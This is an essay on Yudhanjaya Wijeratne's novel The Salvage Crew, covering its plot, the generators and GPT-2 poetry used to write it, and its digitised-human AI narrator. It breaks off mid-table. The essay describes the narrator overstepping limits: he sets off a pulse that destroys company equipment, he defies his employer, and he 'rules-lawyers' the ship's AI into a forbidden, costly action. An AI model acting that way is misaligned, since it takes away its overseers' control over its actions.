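# The AI narrator of Yudhanjaya Wijeratne's novel The Salvage Crew

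## The novel, its plot and the programs used to write it

*The Salvage Crew* is a 2020 science fiction novel by the Sri Lankan writer Yudhanjaya Wijeratne. Its narrator, Amber Rose 348, is a man whose mind a company turned into software that it now owns. He supervises three salvage workers on a distant planet, writes poems in his spare time, and ends up speaking for humanity to an alien machine. Wijeratne wrote the book with the help of several computer programs, including a language model that produced the narrator's poems. The novel came out two years before ChatGPT made such models familiar to the public.

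Wijeratne had already published the novels *Numbercaste* (2017) and *The Inhuman Race* (2018). He was also a senior researcher on the data, algorithms and policy team at LIRNEasia, a think tank, according to Governing Health Futures 2030's biography, *Yudhanjaya Wijeratne*. He studied misinformation and language processing, so text-generating software was close to his ordinary work.

Aethon Books (2020) published the print and ebook editions on 27 October 2020. Podium Entertainment released the audiobook the same day, according to its page for *The Salvage Crew* (2020). The actor Nathan Fillion reads the recording, which is 8 hours and 22 minutes long. It became one of the most listened-to works of fiction on Audible, according to Religion News Service's *In 'The Salvage Crew,' a Buddhist AI poet seeks aliens and enlightenment*.

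### The plot

Centuries from now, the United Nations and a rival body, the Outer Reaches Colonial Association, are settling planets around other stars. A UN colony ship, the *Damn Right I Ate the Apple*, crashed on the planet Urmagon Beta (spelled Urmahon Beta in some blurbs). According to The Hindu, the wreck still holds valuable technology about a century later, and the UN wants it back. The UN gives the contract to Planetary Crusade Services (PCS), which Nicoll (2021), in *Another Day Older*, notes was the lowest bidder. PCS sends Amber Rose 348 down in a drop pod with a crew of three. His job title is Overseer, and the crew call him OC.

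OC thinks poorly of the crew, and their files give him reason to. Eric Hendel describes their histories in his review for the magazine Strange Horizons. Simon Joosten, the geologist, spent his childhood wired into a violent simulated world while a corporation broadcast his life as reality television. Anna Agarwal, the doctor, has credentials so good that OC believes her identity is fake. Milo Kalik, the engineer, was demoted in three previous jobs, and his employers never recorded why. PCS will abandon the three unless they recover enough from the wreck to meet a target value.

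In the early chapters, the crew builds a base and looks for food. They then discover that the planet is less empty than PCS had told them. Huge animals that no survey had recorded stampede towards the camp, flesh-eating micro-machines infest the area, and monoliths that somebody must have built stand scattered across the land. A second ship is also in orbit. It belongs to MercerCorp, a rival company whose part-machine mercenaries, the Mercers, reached the planet first.

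OC finds one of the Mercers injured. She attacks the crew, and Simon shoots her dead, but micro-machines infect him. To slow the infection, OC sets off an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics, but it also destroys most of the crew's advanced equipment. OC asks PCS for help, and Black Orchid, another of its machine minds, refuses because of the cost. OC resolves to finish the salvage anyway and bring all three of his people home alive.

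They finish it, though they have to fight the Mercers several more times. OC also restarts Shen, a service android he found with the corpses of the original colonists. Shen can do basic chores, and everyone treats it as non-sentient. But the Mercer ship attacks the PCS ship that was going to collect them, which delays the pickup. While they wait, a blizzard wipes out their farm, food runs short, Anna and Milo fight constantly, and Simon gets sicker. Something that looks like Simon lures Shen away from the camp and searches its mind for information about humanity. Simon kills himself, and a Mercer shoots Milo dead.

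Shen then returns, controlled by Beacon, an alien machine intelligence that covers the planet and has caused many of the crew's misfortunes. Beacon is looking for minds it thinks worth contacting, and OC's poetry persuades it that he has one. It moves him from the landed pod into the PCS ship. He and Anna, the only survivor of the three, travel home and tell the public how PCS treats its workers. At the end, Beacon is sending them to meet more advanced intelligences, and OC is preparing to lead the combined fleets of Earth's governments and companies outward.

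OC narrates nearly all of this. The Unseen Library's *The Salvage Crew by Yudhanjaya Wijeratne* mentions that the human crew get a few interludes of their own. One scene follows Shen.

### The Simulation Dream

Wijeratne did not plan the blizzard, the animals, the quarrels or the Mercer raids. His *Foreword to the Salvage Crew* (2020) explains that the book grew out of what Tynan Sylvester, the designer of the colony-building game *RimWorld*, called the Simulation Dream. This is the hope that a world with enough interacting parts (people, weather, objects) will produce complex stories without anyone plotting them.

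Sylvester explains that this can work because of apophenia, the human habit of finding meaningful patterns in random events. If a game lowers a cook's mood score one day and an unrelated random event burns down the kitchen the next, a player will readily tell this as the story of the cook's revenge, though nothing in the program represents revenge. Players of *Dwarf Fortress*, another game of this type, have written chronicles of their settlements in this way, and Wijeratne names one of these chronicles, *Boatmurdered*, as an inspiration.

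Wijeratne first tried to build an engine that would simulate everything, including characters and worlds. He gave up after a few months, expecting that he would otherwise spend five years on "a substandard clone of Rimworld". He kept a handful of small programs that each supplied one element of the story.

Wijeratne created the planet with a modified version of a world generator written by a programmer known as Zarkonnen. The weather came from a Markov chain, which is a set of possible states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to any other or staying put. The next state depends only on the present one.

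Here is a three-state example. The numbers are an illustration and not the ones Wijeratne used.

| Today | Clear tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Storm tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Storm | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The weather table can be run with a ten-sided die. On a clear day, a roll of 1 to 7 keeps the sky clear and 8 to 10 brings rain. On a rainy day, 1 to 3 clears the sky, 4 to 7 means more rain and 8 to 10 brings a storm. On a stormy day, 1 to 6 eases the storm to rain and 7 to 10 keeps it going. Starting from a clear day, rolls of 9, 5, 8, 2 and 3 make the next five days rain, rain, storm, rain and clear. A storm can't directly follow a clear day, because that entry in the table is zero. There must be a day of rain in between, so the chance of a storm two days after a clear day is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. Over a long run, two days in five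 are clear, two in five rainy and one in five stormy.

Because of those zeros, a chain suits a novelist better than a plain random draw. In January 2021, Wijeratne told The Creative Penn, a podcast for writers, that he wanted weather that built up and cleared gradually instead of jumping between sunshine and thunder. His program gave him a weather report for each chapter.

He used the same kind of chain for the characters' moods. He wrote the fights between Anna and Milo, but the chain determined when they happened. He explained in Runalong the Shelves' *Interviewing Yudhanjaya Wijeratne* that the three crew members, the Mercers and the Mercers' attacks all began as sets of statistics from code in R, a programming language for data analysis. He ran the weather chain in a spreadsheet because he was "feeling lazy".

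### From outputs to scenes

None of these programs wrote a sentence of the story. They generated a few facts at a time, which Wijeratne had to turn into a story. In his favourite example, which he told in both interviews, the weather chain turned colder and reached snow at the same point that the event generator produced three Mercers and another salvage run. The crew would be unable to see camouflaged attackers in the snow, so he wrote the journey as one of terror and used the snow to mark a change of tone for the whole book.

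Wijeratne's two accounts differ on where the idea of adaptive camouflage came from. He told The Creative Penn that the character generator had given it to at least one attacker. A month later, he told Runalong the Shelves that he had thought of it himself after seeing the other results. Perhaps he no longer remembered. After an author spends months reacting to prompts, it is hard to separate the prompts from the reactions, which makes it difficult to measure how much of the book the programs contributed.

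Wijeratne had the narrator and the alien in mind from the start, which gave him the beginning and the end. The middle came largely from the programs. He said that almost all the fights surprised him, and so did the way the crew fell back on farming and medieval timber building to protect themselves from the giant animals. He described himself to Religion News Service as a spider living on "algorithmically generated flies".

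Wijeratne had a technical reason for not having a machine write the prose too. Researchers had been training neural networks on whole novels, and he had read the results. The networks learned spelling and grammar but handled time and thought badly, and their writing became incoherent after a couple of paragraphs. A story has layers, such as plot, character and the reader's feelings, but the researchers had fed it in as a single stream of text. So he borrowed a method from video games, where programmers had long generated worlds and events piece by piece, and joined the pieces himself.

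Wijeratne said the book took him three months, with no writer's block, compared with his usual year to year and a half. That doesn't include the time he spent on the programs, and in the same interview he said that working this way took a lot more effort than simply writing a book. The benefit he describes most convincingly is that he had fun working with a fresh set of odd facts each day.

Wijeratne modelled the partnership on chess players who team up with computers. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world. Kasparov then promoted a form of the game he called Advanced Chess, in which both players have a computer's help. A human and computer playing together are also called a centaur. Wijeratne was taken with reports that amateurs skilled at working with a chess program could play at grandmaster level, because they suggested that machines might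 open an art to more people rather than push them out of it.

Wijeratne's comparison to Kasparov playing with a chess engine is looser than he makes it sound. A chess program can rate the moves it suggests because chess has a winner. Wijeratne's generators made random suggestions and could not assess whether a blizzard, for example, would help the story, so he made all the judgements himself. His use of them was closer to the way a game master uses dice in a tabletop game.

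Apophenia also works differently in a novel than in a game. A *RimWorld* player sees raw events and supplies the meaning. A reader of *The Salvage Crew* sees events that Wijeratne has already selected and connected, so most of the pattern is on the page. Hendel, in Strange Horizons, found the early crises plainly random but was still devastated by what happened to the crew. That is good evidence that an author can build a moving story from random events, but weaker evidence that readers will find a story in random events no author has shaped.

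### The machine poet

The poems are the exception, because they include words that a program produced. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model. OpenAI had trained this neural network on a large body of web text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model generates text by repeatedly adding its prediction to the text and predicting what comes next. OpenAI at first held back the full version because it feared misuse, and released a small one with 117 million parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

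Wijeratne downloaded the small one and, in April 2019, retrained it on English translations of Chinese poetry from the Tang dynasty, chiefly by Du Fu and Li Bai, who lived in the eighth century. This kind of retraining, called fine-tuning, starts from the numbers OpenAI had already found and continues training on a much smaller collection of text. The model keeps its general grasp of English but becomes more likely to predict words about rivers, moonlight and exile. According to *OSUN*, Wijeratne's later history of the project, which reprints his original post about it, the first attempt took him about three hours, mostly spent on code problems. He chose six of the ten poems to print and cut at most two lines from each.

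The model had copied a good deal from its small collection of poems, although he thought it had copied surprisingly few stock phrases. "The Hard Road", one of the six, follows Witter Bynner's 1929 translation of the Li Bai poem of that name almost word for word, but lacks the first four lines and one repeated phrase. A small collection makes this likely, because a model trained on the same few poems over and over can learn to reproduce them. Others of the six, such as "The Lament of the Attacking Emperor", seem to be freer mixtures.

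For the novel he sifted through far more poems, over 800 according to *OSUN*, while his own page for *The Salvage Crew* (2020) mentions thousands generated. He looked for poems that were useful to the story and slightly strange, as if not quite translated. He sometimes stitched together lines from several poems or changed a word or two. The foreword calls this minor editing, and the changes to individual sentences were small. He insists that lines like "maidenhood is done away with the midnight bell" surprised him as much as anyone. But choosing one poem out of hundreds and deciding which line follows which is a large part of what a poet does, so the finished verses are more Wijeratne's own than the word "minor" suggests.

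Before the novel, Wijeratne named the program OSUN and briefly ran an Instagram account for it, partly as a joke about the short inspirational verse then popular on the site. He laid the poems out over images by hand and took the poet's face from StyleGAN, a program that generates photographs of people who do not exist. A script followed other poets, liked and commented on their posts, and within three days unfollowed anyone who had not followed back. Wijeratne's *OSUN The Poetry Machine* reports that the account had a little over a hundred followers. Some of them commented on how meaningful the poems were.

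The follower count is weak evidence of the poems' quality, because a script that likes posts and follows accounts will get some likes and follows back whatever it posts. The comments are more interesting, but Instagram users praise freely and the account had a human face on it. Wijeratne judged that OSUN matched or beat most of the poetry on Instagram but could not have written Tennyson's "Ulysses" or anything by T. S. Eliot. He thought that machines could already imitate art that takes little effort, and that the boundary of what they could imitate was moving. The poems faced an easier test in the novel than on Instagram, because a reader who knows that the poet is a machine will forgive, or even enjoy, a line that does not quite make sense.

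### A dead end that was not one

By January 2021 OpenAI had released GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, but Wijeratne did not plan to use it. He told The Creative Penn that transformers, the type of neural network behind both models, "look like a dead end". He could retrain GPT-2 on his home computer, but he estimated that retraining GPT-3 would require about $4 million worth of equipment. He also considered it inefficient brute force to pile up data until a model became good at patterns. He planned to rely on a galaxy generator for his next book.

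He was wrong about the architecture. Transformers went on to power ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the leading language models since then, and brute force brought large improvements, including the ability to keep track of a plot. He correctly predicted that large companies would dominate the expensive work, but he did not foresee that some of them would give capable models away, so that people with modest equipment could continue retraining them at home.

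For the sequel, *Pilgrim Machines* (2024), Wijeratne generated the speech of an alien called the Stranger with a variant of Eluwa, a model he had trained himself on top of OPT, a family of transformers released by Meta. He wanted a voice whose syntax was broken but whose meaning still came through. According to his *Afterword to Pilgrim Machines* (2024), he wrote everything else in the book himself. He also built the galaxy generator, mostly to see what he could do in a few days.

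## What kind of mind the narrator is

OC is much easier to follow than the Stranger because he began as a man. He is a digitised human whose mind now runs as software, although reviewers mostly call him an AI, and so does Wijeratne. The Hindu calls him "a kind of hybrid AI". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wijeratne, Yudhanjaya* describes him as a "Brain in a Box" inside a shipmind, which is misleading because he has no living brain and doesn't get a ship until the end.

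Until then he is a drop pod, stuck where it landed, so Simon, Anna and Milo have to do the walking, building and digging. One reviewer on NetGalley, a site that gives out advance copies, says the pod is 50 miles from the first salvage site. The pod is his first command. If he does well he can move up to a better body, and in a few decades perhaps to a large ship, according to The Irresponsible Reader, a book blog. Hendel, in Strange Horizons, suspects that "Amber Rose 348" is the label on the hardware rather than a person's name, and the book's other AIs are named after flowers too. The name left one listener unsure whether the narrator was male or female, but the narrator remembers being "a young boy".

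### How he became software

Published accounts of the narrator's origin disagree. Before the book came out, Bennett described him as a "human-convict-turned-AI-overseer" in the SYFY Wire article *Firefly's Nathan Fillion aims to misbehave in space again as AI narrator*. Religion News Service reports that the narrator agreed to let the company turn him into a program, and quotes him recalling the officials' sales pitch.

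The second version is much better supported. In lines that readers copied from the novel onto Goodreads' *The Salvage Crew Quotes*, he remembers turning back towards the family farm on a planet called Cassius and realising he didn't want to go. He had "spoken with starships", and the people at home would not understand what he had become. This suggests he had a career in space rather than a prison sentence. The Irresponsible Reader describes an engineer who spent his whole working life in space. The NetGalley reviewer says he worked for PCS as a human, became a super-soldier, and then agreed to digitisation. Runalong the Shelves adds that he hoped for immortality. None of these sources mentions a crime. Bennett's article also gets the mission wrong, with OC looking after settlers who are preparing for more settlers to arrive, so the convict may come from an early or garbled description.

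PCS considered which parts of the man's mind to copy. In another passage on Goodreads, the narrator describes the alternative of a human mind without fear or happiness, focused on a single task. The designers decided that fear was "too important a feedback mechanism" to remove, because a mind learns from it. They left his generation with most of its emotions and "the vague theory that time would teach us" how to use them. His nervousness is therefore a result of their design, and presumably his temper is too.

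### The other minds in the book

OC deals with several other minds that are partly or wholly mechanical, and they differ in where they came from.

| Mind | Ever human? | Body |
|---|---|---|
| OC | Yes | A drop pod, later a ship |
| Black Orchid | Probably | PCS hardware |
| Ship | No sign of it | The PCS ship in orbit |
| Shen | No | A service android |
| The Mercers | Yes, and still partly flesh | Human bodies rebuilt with machinery |
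| Beacon | No | A system covering the planet |

Black Orchid is the closest to OC. In a speech that Hendel quotes, Black Orchid talks of "CREATURES LIKE YOU AND I", for whom there is no "SLOW SAD SUICIDE OF THE FLESH". This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Black Orchid is also a digitised human. If so, both began as human minds, but only one kept caring about people.

The transport ship, which everyone calls Ship, is far simpler. Another NetGalley reviewer recounts that when OC asks it to report anything unusual in orbit, it sends him information about the planet's two moons. Shen is also literal-minded and refers to itself as "Unit". The Hindu quotes its reflection that storytelling means assembling facts into "sequential output that is pleasurable for end recipient", which is a fair description of how Wijeratne wrote the book. The thought is odd for a machine that everybody treats as non-sentient,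 and Wijeratne makes that label harder to accept by giving Shen a scene from its own point of view.

Unlike OC, who lost his body but kept his personality, the Mercers still have much of their flesh, some of it rotting, and show little personality that the crew can reach. An alien civilisation built Beacon, so it has no human ancestry.

### Why Wijeratne chose a digitised human

Wijeratne himself raised the objection to a narrator like OC. He told Runalong the Shelves that a lot of people "default to imagining AI as a digitized human", which excludes a mind that is truly unlike a human's. He admires Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* for avoiding this. Its alien, he said, has "no evolutionary need for self-awareness". He also chose *Blindsight* when the interviewer asked him for one book that everyone should read.

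Wijeratne took his solution from Cortana, the AI companion in the *Halo* video games. In the games, she was made by imprinting a human mind, which explains why she is quirky and emotional and gives players a reason to grow attached to her. OC also comes from a human mind, so Wijeratne could write a warm, funny, frightened machine without suggesting that machines are naturally like that, and could make Beacon the strange one instead.

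Because OC was once human, he shows readers little about what an AI that was never human would want. He is afraid because people are afraid and PCS left the fear in. His jokes, his homesickness and his attachment to his crew are inherited too. His loyalty to the three of them is no reason to expect the same of a mind that somebody programmed or trained from scratch. Rodrigo (2025), in *Sci-fi, spirituality, and survival*, a review for the Sri Lankan newspaper The Morning, praises him as a challenge to stories about unfeeling, purely logical robots. That gives him too much credit, since his feelings came from a human. A Goodreads reviewer, donna backshall, was more exact. She preferred him to HAL, the computer in *2001*, because HAL was "a human construct" and OC had once been a person.

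He is better evidence of what a machine's circumstances might do to a mind. A company owns him and can move him from one body to another, he may outlast everyone he works with, and he needs other people's hands to get anything done. An AI of any origin could be in that position, and being in it has changed him more than he realises. Mike Finn's Fiction, another book blog, points out that OC thinks of himself as an ex-person but is not "nearly as human in his thoughts and reactions" as he believes. Runalong the Shelves noticed that he is beginning to see humans as something other than what he used to be. He is surprised by the irrational things people do when they dislike each other, and he makes a crew member test food from an alien animal. He is a poor judge of how far he has drifted from being human, so readers have to work it out from what he reveals without meaning to.

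One part of OC, his poetry, was never human. The poems came from GPT-2, and the story treats them as slightly foreign to him. MarilynW, another Goodreads reviewer, describes him waking from a kind of maintenance sleep to find verses he can't remember writing. He finds them as if someone else had left them there, which parallels their real origin in a language model, whether or not Wijeratne planned it.

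### An angry drop pod

Much of the comedy comes from OC's scorn for those around him. A NetGalley reviewer quotes his complaint, "I'm surrounded by idiots". When Milo announces that winter is coming, OC asks whether the temperature, the wind or the snow on the ground gave it away. He thinks the company's slogan about colonisation support makes PCS sound as if "the Pope blessed us to go conquer Space Jerusalem". He addresses something, probably an animal, as "you horrible wet thing". Wijeratne calls OC "a bored AI poet" on his page for the book and "less-than-Zen" in the foreword. In *Afterword to the Choir of Hatred*, Wijeratne (2024) summed up the first book in the series as "the nervous wreck making first contact".

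Wijeratne modelled OC on himself playing *RimWorld*. He told Runalong the Shelves that a few hours into a colony game he turns into OC, except that he takes smoke breaks instead of writing poetry, and complains to his cat about the colonists. He began with the image of "an angry drop-pod yelling at a bunch of colonists" and raging at the corporations that run everything. This explains much of how the book reads, since a player looks down on the colony from above, gives orders, and watches small people ignore them. Hendel thought that parts of the novel resemble someone describing a session of a strategy game, but that the voice kept those parts from faltering.

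Unlike a player who loses a colonist, OC can't start again when one of his crew dies. His insults rarely turn cruel, and when he describes what a corporation did to Simon as a child, he is angry on Simon's behalf and calls the audience "sick bastards". This is his first command, and he seems to know his limits. He remembers his father telling him that life is like a marching band, which begins with the tunes it knows, gets ambitious when the crowd cheers, and ends up playing something far beyond its ability.

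The crew miss most of this charm. Wijeratne prints OC's narration as ordinary prose but everything he says aloud in capital letters, so that even words of comfort look like shouting. Hendel argues that the gap between the man the reader knows and the machine the crew hear makes OC's technology seem "imperfect and isolating". In the passages Hendel quotes, Black Orchid, Shen and Beacon speak in capitals too, so OC's speech looks just like that of the colleague who would let the crew die and the alien that torments them. The crew don't have access to his narration, so they have to infer the difference from what he does.

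### Buddhism and rebirth

OC remembers the company's officials telling him, "You are a Nyogi Buddhist. Think of it as rebirth." Wijeratne's page for the book calls this a neo-Buddhist past, and MarilynW had the impression that PCS required its candidates to be Buddhists. Such a requirement would make sense, since someone who expects another life may be less afraid of giving up this one.

The offer was not quite honest, though. Most Buddhist schools deny that an unchanging soul passes from one life to the next, and people do not usually remember their earlier lives. OC kept his memories, habits and wants. One line of the novel reads, "The soul is in the software, after all," which is closer to the company's view than to the Buddha's. He got a longer stretch of the same life, with the same worries about time and money. Religion News Service quotes his remark that nobody gets to choose their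 next life, even as software.

He takes the religion seriously all the same. When one of the crew falls gravely ill, he wonders what they did in a past life to cause it. He also swears in Buddhist terms, condemning people and animals to humiliating reincarnations. He once wishes that someone's assets would turn into goats and that the goats would "be reborn as lettuce", and he suggests that Black Orchid be reborn as "a colony of intestinal bacteria".

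The other AIs reproach OC for clinging to human worries and wanting company. Their complaint has a basis in Buddhism, whose second noble truth traces suffering to craving and whose third holds that suffering ends when craving does. By that standard Black Orchid has made more progress than OC. But Buddhism teaches compassion as well as detachment, and Black Orchid has only detachment. OC's craving for company is tied to his concern for the crew, and he probably couldn't have lost one and kept the other. Wijeratne doesn't seem to want him to lose the craving. He told Religion News Service that he had left "the militant Buddhism of my childhood" for something more personal, and that he was not enlightened but was learning to live with a few desires and drop the rest.

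Rodrigo complained that the novel explains very little of its Buddhist philosophy, which makes its ideas about rebirth hard for non-Buddhists to follow. One NetGalley reviewer said much the same, while another singled out the reincarnation jokes as a delight.

### Nathan Fillion's reading

Many people know OC only through Fillion's narration of the audiobook. It was Fillion's first, and he told SYFY Wire that he had finally found "an AI inner monologue I can relate to". Wijeratne compared hearing the recording to Trent Reznor hearing Johnny Cash's version of his song "Hurt". He said Fillion "basically took OC and made him whole". Wijeratne now hears OC in Fillion's voice, though Anna, Simon and Milo still sound different in his head.

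AudioFile, a magazine that reviews audiobooks, was less sure. It praised the wry humour, and the tenderness and sorrow with which Fillion conveys OC's realisation that the mission has become a nightmare, but found the performance "somewhat marred by imprecise enunciation and overexaggerated volume shifts". Listeners on NetGalley were also divided. Several thought Fillion was the best thing about the book. Others complained of near-whispers, long pauses and a hurried pace, and one gave up 15 per cent of the way in. Some of the trouble with volume, though not the enunciation, may come from the text, because anyone reading it aloud has to find a way to voice a character who thinks in ordinary type and talks in capitals.

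Fillion also changes how far a listener trusts OC. The Irresponsible Reader thought his charm was worth up to a full star because it makes people like OC and believe in him. Mike Finn, who bought the book to hear Fillion, said he made the AI "a reassuring presence just because he's Nathan Fillion". But Finn eventually became unsure whether he liked OC or would side with him against the crew. Print readers don't have Fillion's voice to reassure them, so they can come to the same doubts more easily.

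## Whose orders the narrator follows

OC takes orders from PCS and gives them to the crew. PCS wants a profit from the wreck, and according to Hendel's review in Strange Horizons, OC has to check that the mission has made one before he calls Ship to take everybody home. Simon, Anna and Milo want to survive, rest now and then, and get paid. OC wants to finish the salvage and keep his people alive, though Runalong the Shelves points out that he would much rather be writing poetry.

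He also has a selfish reason to please PCS. Success would bring him a better body, so he puts his own future at risk whenever he goes against the company. Robin, a reviewer on Goodreads, says he has to succeed to "continue to exist", but that may overstate it, since other reviewers mention only promotion. MarilynW describes him as still trying to prove himself centuries after he became software.

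### Supervising people who want a day off

Umang Poddar, who reviewed the novel for the Mithila Review in 2021, sees a "machine v. human" divide between OC and his crew. The machine is "breathing down their necks" and monitors everything they do, while the humans "need a celebration every now and then". Poddar attributes the conflict to their different roles. He compares it to working for a company like Amazon, where people have to match the speed of computers and are miserable as a result.

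OC watches the crew closely. A reader on LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, quoted a passage in which OC studies how Anna is coping with shock. He decides that she has gone through a "scrubbing phase" and into "what we call hypercompetence", meaning habits that will give her the best chance of survival, "or so the human thinks". The "we" presumably refers to overseers. He may well be worried about her, but he sounds bureaucratic. Mike Finn's Fiction makes a similar point about the start of the book, where OC assesses the crew like machine parts that he suspects are not from the original manufacturer.

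OC watches the crew but has little control over them. The Irresponsible Reader reports that they begin ignoring orders and protocol almost as soon as they land. Local plants and animals, their own quarrels and some questionable vodka distilling distract them from building the base. Runalong the Shelves adds that Milo seems to resent women telling him what to do. OC's pod cannot move, so he cannot physically force anyone back to work. He can shout, and he recites his poems to encourage them.

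The Amazon comparison fits the monitoring and the pressure to keep working. OC doesn't dig, get cold or need feeding, so he can easily underestimate how hard a day's work is for the people who do. But unlike a warehouse's software, he is growing attached to his three workers, and he can't replace any of them. If they stop working, they will probably die on the planet. A human foreman stranded there would have pushed them too, so much of what Poddar describes is ordinary conflict between a supervisor and workers.

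### The electromagnetic pulse

OC's most drastic decision for the crew is to set off the electromagnetic pulse that slows Simon's infection. Someone else has to carry out most of his orders, which gives the crew a chance to ignore them, but he could set off the pulse himself.

The pulse gave Simon a better chance of living, but it deprived Anna and Milo of equipment that they also needed to survive. PCS lost property, and the salvage became harder. An overseer who cared only about the target value might have kept the equipment and let Simon die. OC's decision was humane but high-handed, because it risked two people's safety to help a third. It gave Simon only some more time, though OC had no way of knowing that.

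He shares out the risk differently when he makes one crew member test food from an alien animal so that all three can eat. He doesn't seem to have a fixed rule for whose safety comes first. Runalong the Shelves describes him as new to salvage missions and thinking on his "metaphorical feet", which fits both decisions.

### The 70 per cent threshold

PCS set the terms of the job to serve its own interests. According to Poddar, it gives the crew insurance cover only if they recover at least 70 per cent of the salvage target.

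Under this rule, the crew are furthest from qualifying for cover when they have just landed, know little about the planet and have recovered nothing, which is also a time of great danger. If the cover extends back to earlier injuries once they reach 70 per cent, it works as a bonus for success, and otherwise it is hardly insurance. The rule would also tempt a crew stuck at 650 units to make one more dangerous trip, because another 50 would qualify them for cover. PCS also has less reason to spend money protecting people who will have no claim if the job fails.

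Jaideep Unudurti, who reviewed the book for The Hindu, called it "space opera for the gig economy". Gig workers are hired one job at a time, with little security. Unudurti writes that the speed of light limited what people could do in space in older stories, while the limit in this novel is the "cost of doing business". He connects this to the present, when businessmen such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos drive space exploration more than governments do. He quotes one of the novel's machine minds telling OC that "everything in the universe is a function of budget and power". Wijeratne evidently likes this reading, because his page for the novel advertises "gig-economy capitalism".

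The crew resemble gig workers in that they got the job because they were available at short notice, their boss is software, and they bear most of the loss if the job goes wrong. The term is slightly inaccurate, because gig companies usually treat their workers as independent contractors, while PCS has its crew on a payroll and keeps files on their careers. OC is in a worse position than a gig worker, because PCS owns him and he can't resign.

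### Black Orchid's argument

OC asks PCS for more supplies, and Black Orchid refuses. The reply, which Hendel quotes, is insulting, but it also contains an argument with three premises:

1. The crew are "SOME OF THE WORST WE HAVE ON FILE".
2. They would cost the company less dead than alive. Some things, Black Orchid says, "WOULD BE BETTER OFF PAYROLL THAN ON".
3. OC doesn't have to die with them. He can escape as long as Ship stays in orbit, and the only risk that minds like theirs take is running out of fuel before the job is done.

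Black Orchid concludes that OC should cut his losses. Mike Finn's Fiction says people expect this of an AI overseer, so Black Orchid is recommending normal practice.

OC can hardly dispute the first premise, because he has been complaining about the crew since the opening pages. He might have disputed it later, since MarilynW writes that each of the three rises far above his first opinion of them. He also doesn't try to counter the second premise by showing that the crew are worth the money. The third turns out to be partly false, because the Mercer ship later attacks the PCS ship, so fuel is not the only danger. But OC doesn't know that yet, and he decides to stay while he still believes he could leave.

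OC rejects Black Orchid's unstated premise that the crew should matter to him only as much as they are worth to PCS. Without that premise, Black Orchid has offered him a safe way out but no reason to take it. Their wording shows the disagreement. Black Orchid talks about "THINGS" on a payroll, and OC answers with an obscenity about PCS and a vow to "keep my people alive".

The same vow in which OC defies PCS includes a promise to "finish this run", which is what the company wants. Sabotaging the job might have satisfied his anger, but PCS won't collect a crew that misses its target. He therefore gives PCS its profit in order to get his people home. The plan also keeps his promotion possible, and he may well have noticed that.

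In a 2021 review of the audiobook for the magazine Stupefying Stories, Eric Dontigney describes a point at which OC "rules-lawyers" Ship, arguing from the details of the rules until Ship does something expensive that PCS would normally forbid. So OC gets more help from a simple, literal-minded machine than from Black Orchid, who understands exactly what he wants and why. PCS gave Ship rules but not enough judgement to see when somebody was using them against the company. OC took advantage of this to help his crew, but a greedier overseer could have done the same for himself.

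### Did PCS send the crew to die?

Hendel writes that OC slowly realises that the corrupt AI behind PCS sent the crew to Urmagon Beta to get them killed, and that this is why they are so badly qualified. If he is right, PCS planned three murders, and its refusal to help was part of the plan.

There is some support for this. Hendel also says that PCS should have declared the planet off-limits because of the flesh-eating micro-machines, and Black Orchid says openly that the company would gain from the crew's deaths. But the speech Hendel quotes describes people who are already in trouble, without saying that anyone arranged it. Runalong the Shelves, The Hindu and Dontigney describe a company that treats its workers as expendable or limits what it will spend on saving them, and none mentions a plot to kill the crew.

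The plan would also be strange, because PCS could have fired three unwanted employees for far less than it costs to send them to another star with a drop pod and an overseer. It had a contract to fulfil, needed the crew to work and was going to collect them afterwards. OC's remark that the crew were the people available at short notice explains their poor qualifications more simply.

Hendel may be reporting something OC comes to suspect in the novel, but the events fit better with a company that sent cheap workers to a dangerous place and didn't much care whether they came back. The difference matters less to OC than it would in a court, because either way PCS won't pay to save his crew and he has to save them with what he has.

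### Wijeratne's objection to stories about rogue AIs

Religion News Service reports that Wijeratne had seen too many stories about evil robots and rogue AIs trying to take over the world, and wanted one in which humans and AIs work together in deep space. He told The Creative Penn that people had thrown themselves into "narratives that pit one against the other". His examples included *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator* and legends of golems, the clay servants of Jewish folklore.

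He argued that people adapt to their tools and tend to merge with them. He said a medieval scholar, who had to make his own parchment and perhaps survive a Viking raid to find a book, might think that using a computer was cheating. He called "hybridity" a "far better thesis" than war between people and machines.

The novel supports him in one respect. OC never turns against his crew, and they finish the salvage together. The worst quarrels in the camp are between Anna and Milo. But two of the three crew members die, so OC fulfills the half of his vow that benefits PCS and mostly fails at the other half.

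Those deaths owe more to PCS's refusal to send help and the hardships Beacon caused than to the partnership. Still, the book is much bleaker than Wijeratne's talk of people and machines working together suggests. Unudurti was struck by its extreme violence and wrote that whenever two life forms meet, their first response seems to be to shoot, stab or eat each other.

The partnership is also less equal than the chess teams that inspired it. Wijeratne told The Creative Penn that humans bring wild moves and knowledge from different fields, while the engine brings depth and a memory for past positions. Both partners work towards the same win. On Urmagon Beta, OC does most of the planning and the humans do the physical work, and much of what they win belongs to PCS. This makes the novel more realistic than the chess comparison, because people who work with machines usually do so for an employer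 with its own aims.

Wijeratne departs furthest here from the stories he was tired of. In a typical rogue-AI story, the danger begins when a machine stops obeying its owners. Black Orchid is dangerous because it completely shares its owner's priorities, and OC's crew have a chance only because OC doesn't fully share his owner's. This is a good reason not to assume that an obedient machine is safe, but a weak reason to trust a disobedient one, because OC's attachment to his crew comes from his human past.

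The Mercers make Wijeratne's case for hybridity harder to accept. They have merged with machines more literally than anyone else in the book, and the result is a band of killers. By "merge" Wijeratne presumably meant cooperation more than surgery, but his villains are a reminder that it matters who does the merging and for what purpose.

Beacon is a powerful machine that torments people because it doesn't think they count, which brings it closest to the kind of story Wijeratne wanted to avoid. Black Orchid, by contrast, had a budget to protect. OC broke with PCS over its indifference to his crew, yet he ends the novel as Beacon's ally.

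## The alien's poetry test, the disputed ending and the reviews

An alien civilisation built Beacon to search for intelligent life. Beacon classifies the creatures it finds as flesh or machine, and as functional or literary. Functional creatures can get things done, while literary ones can also make art, which Beacon regards as the mark of intelligence.

| | Functional | Literary |
|---|---|---|
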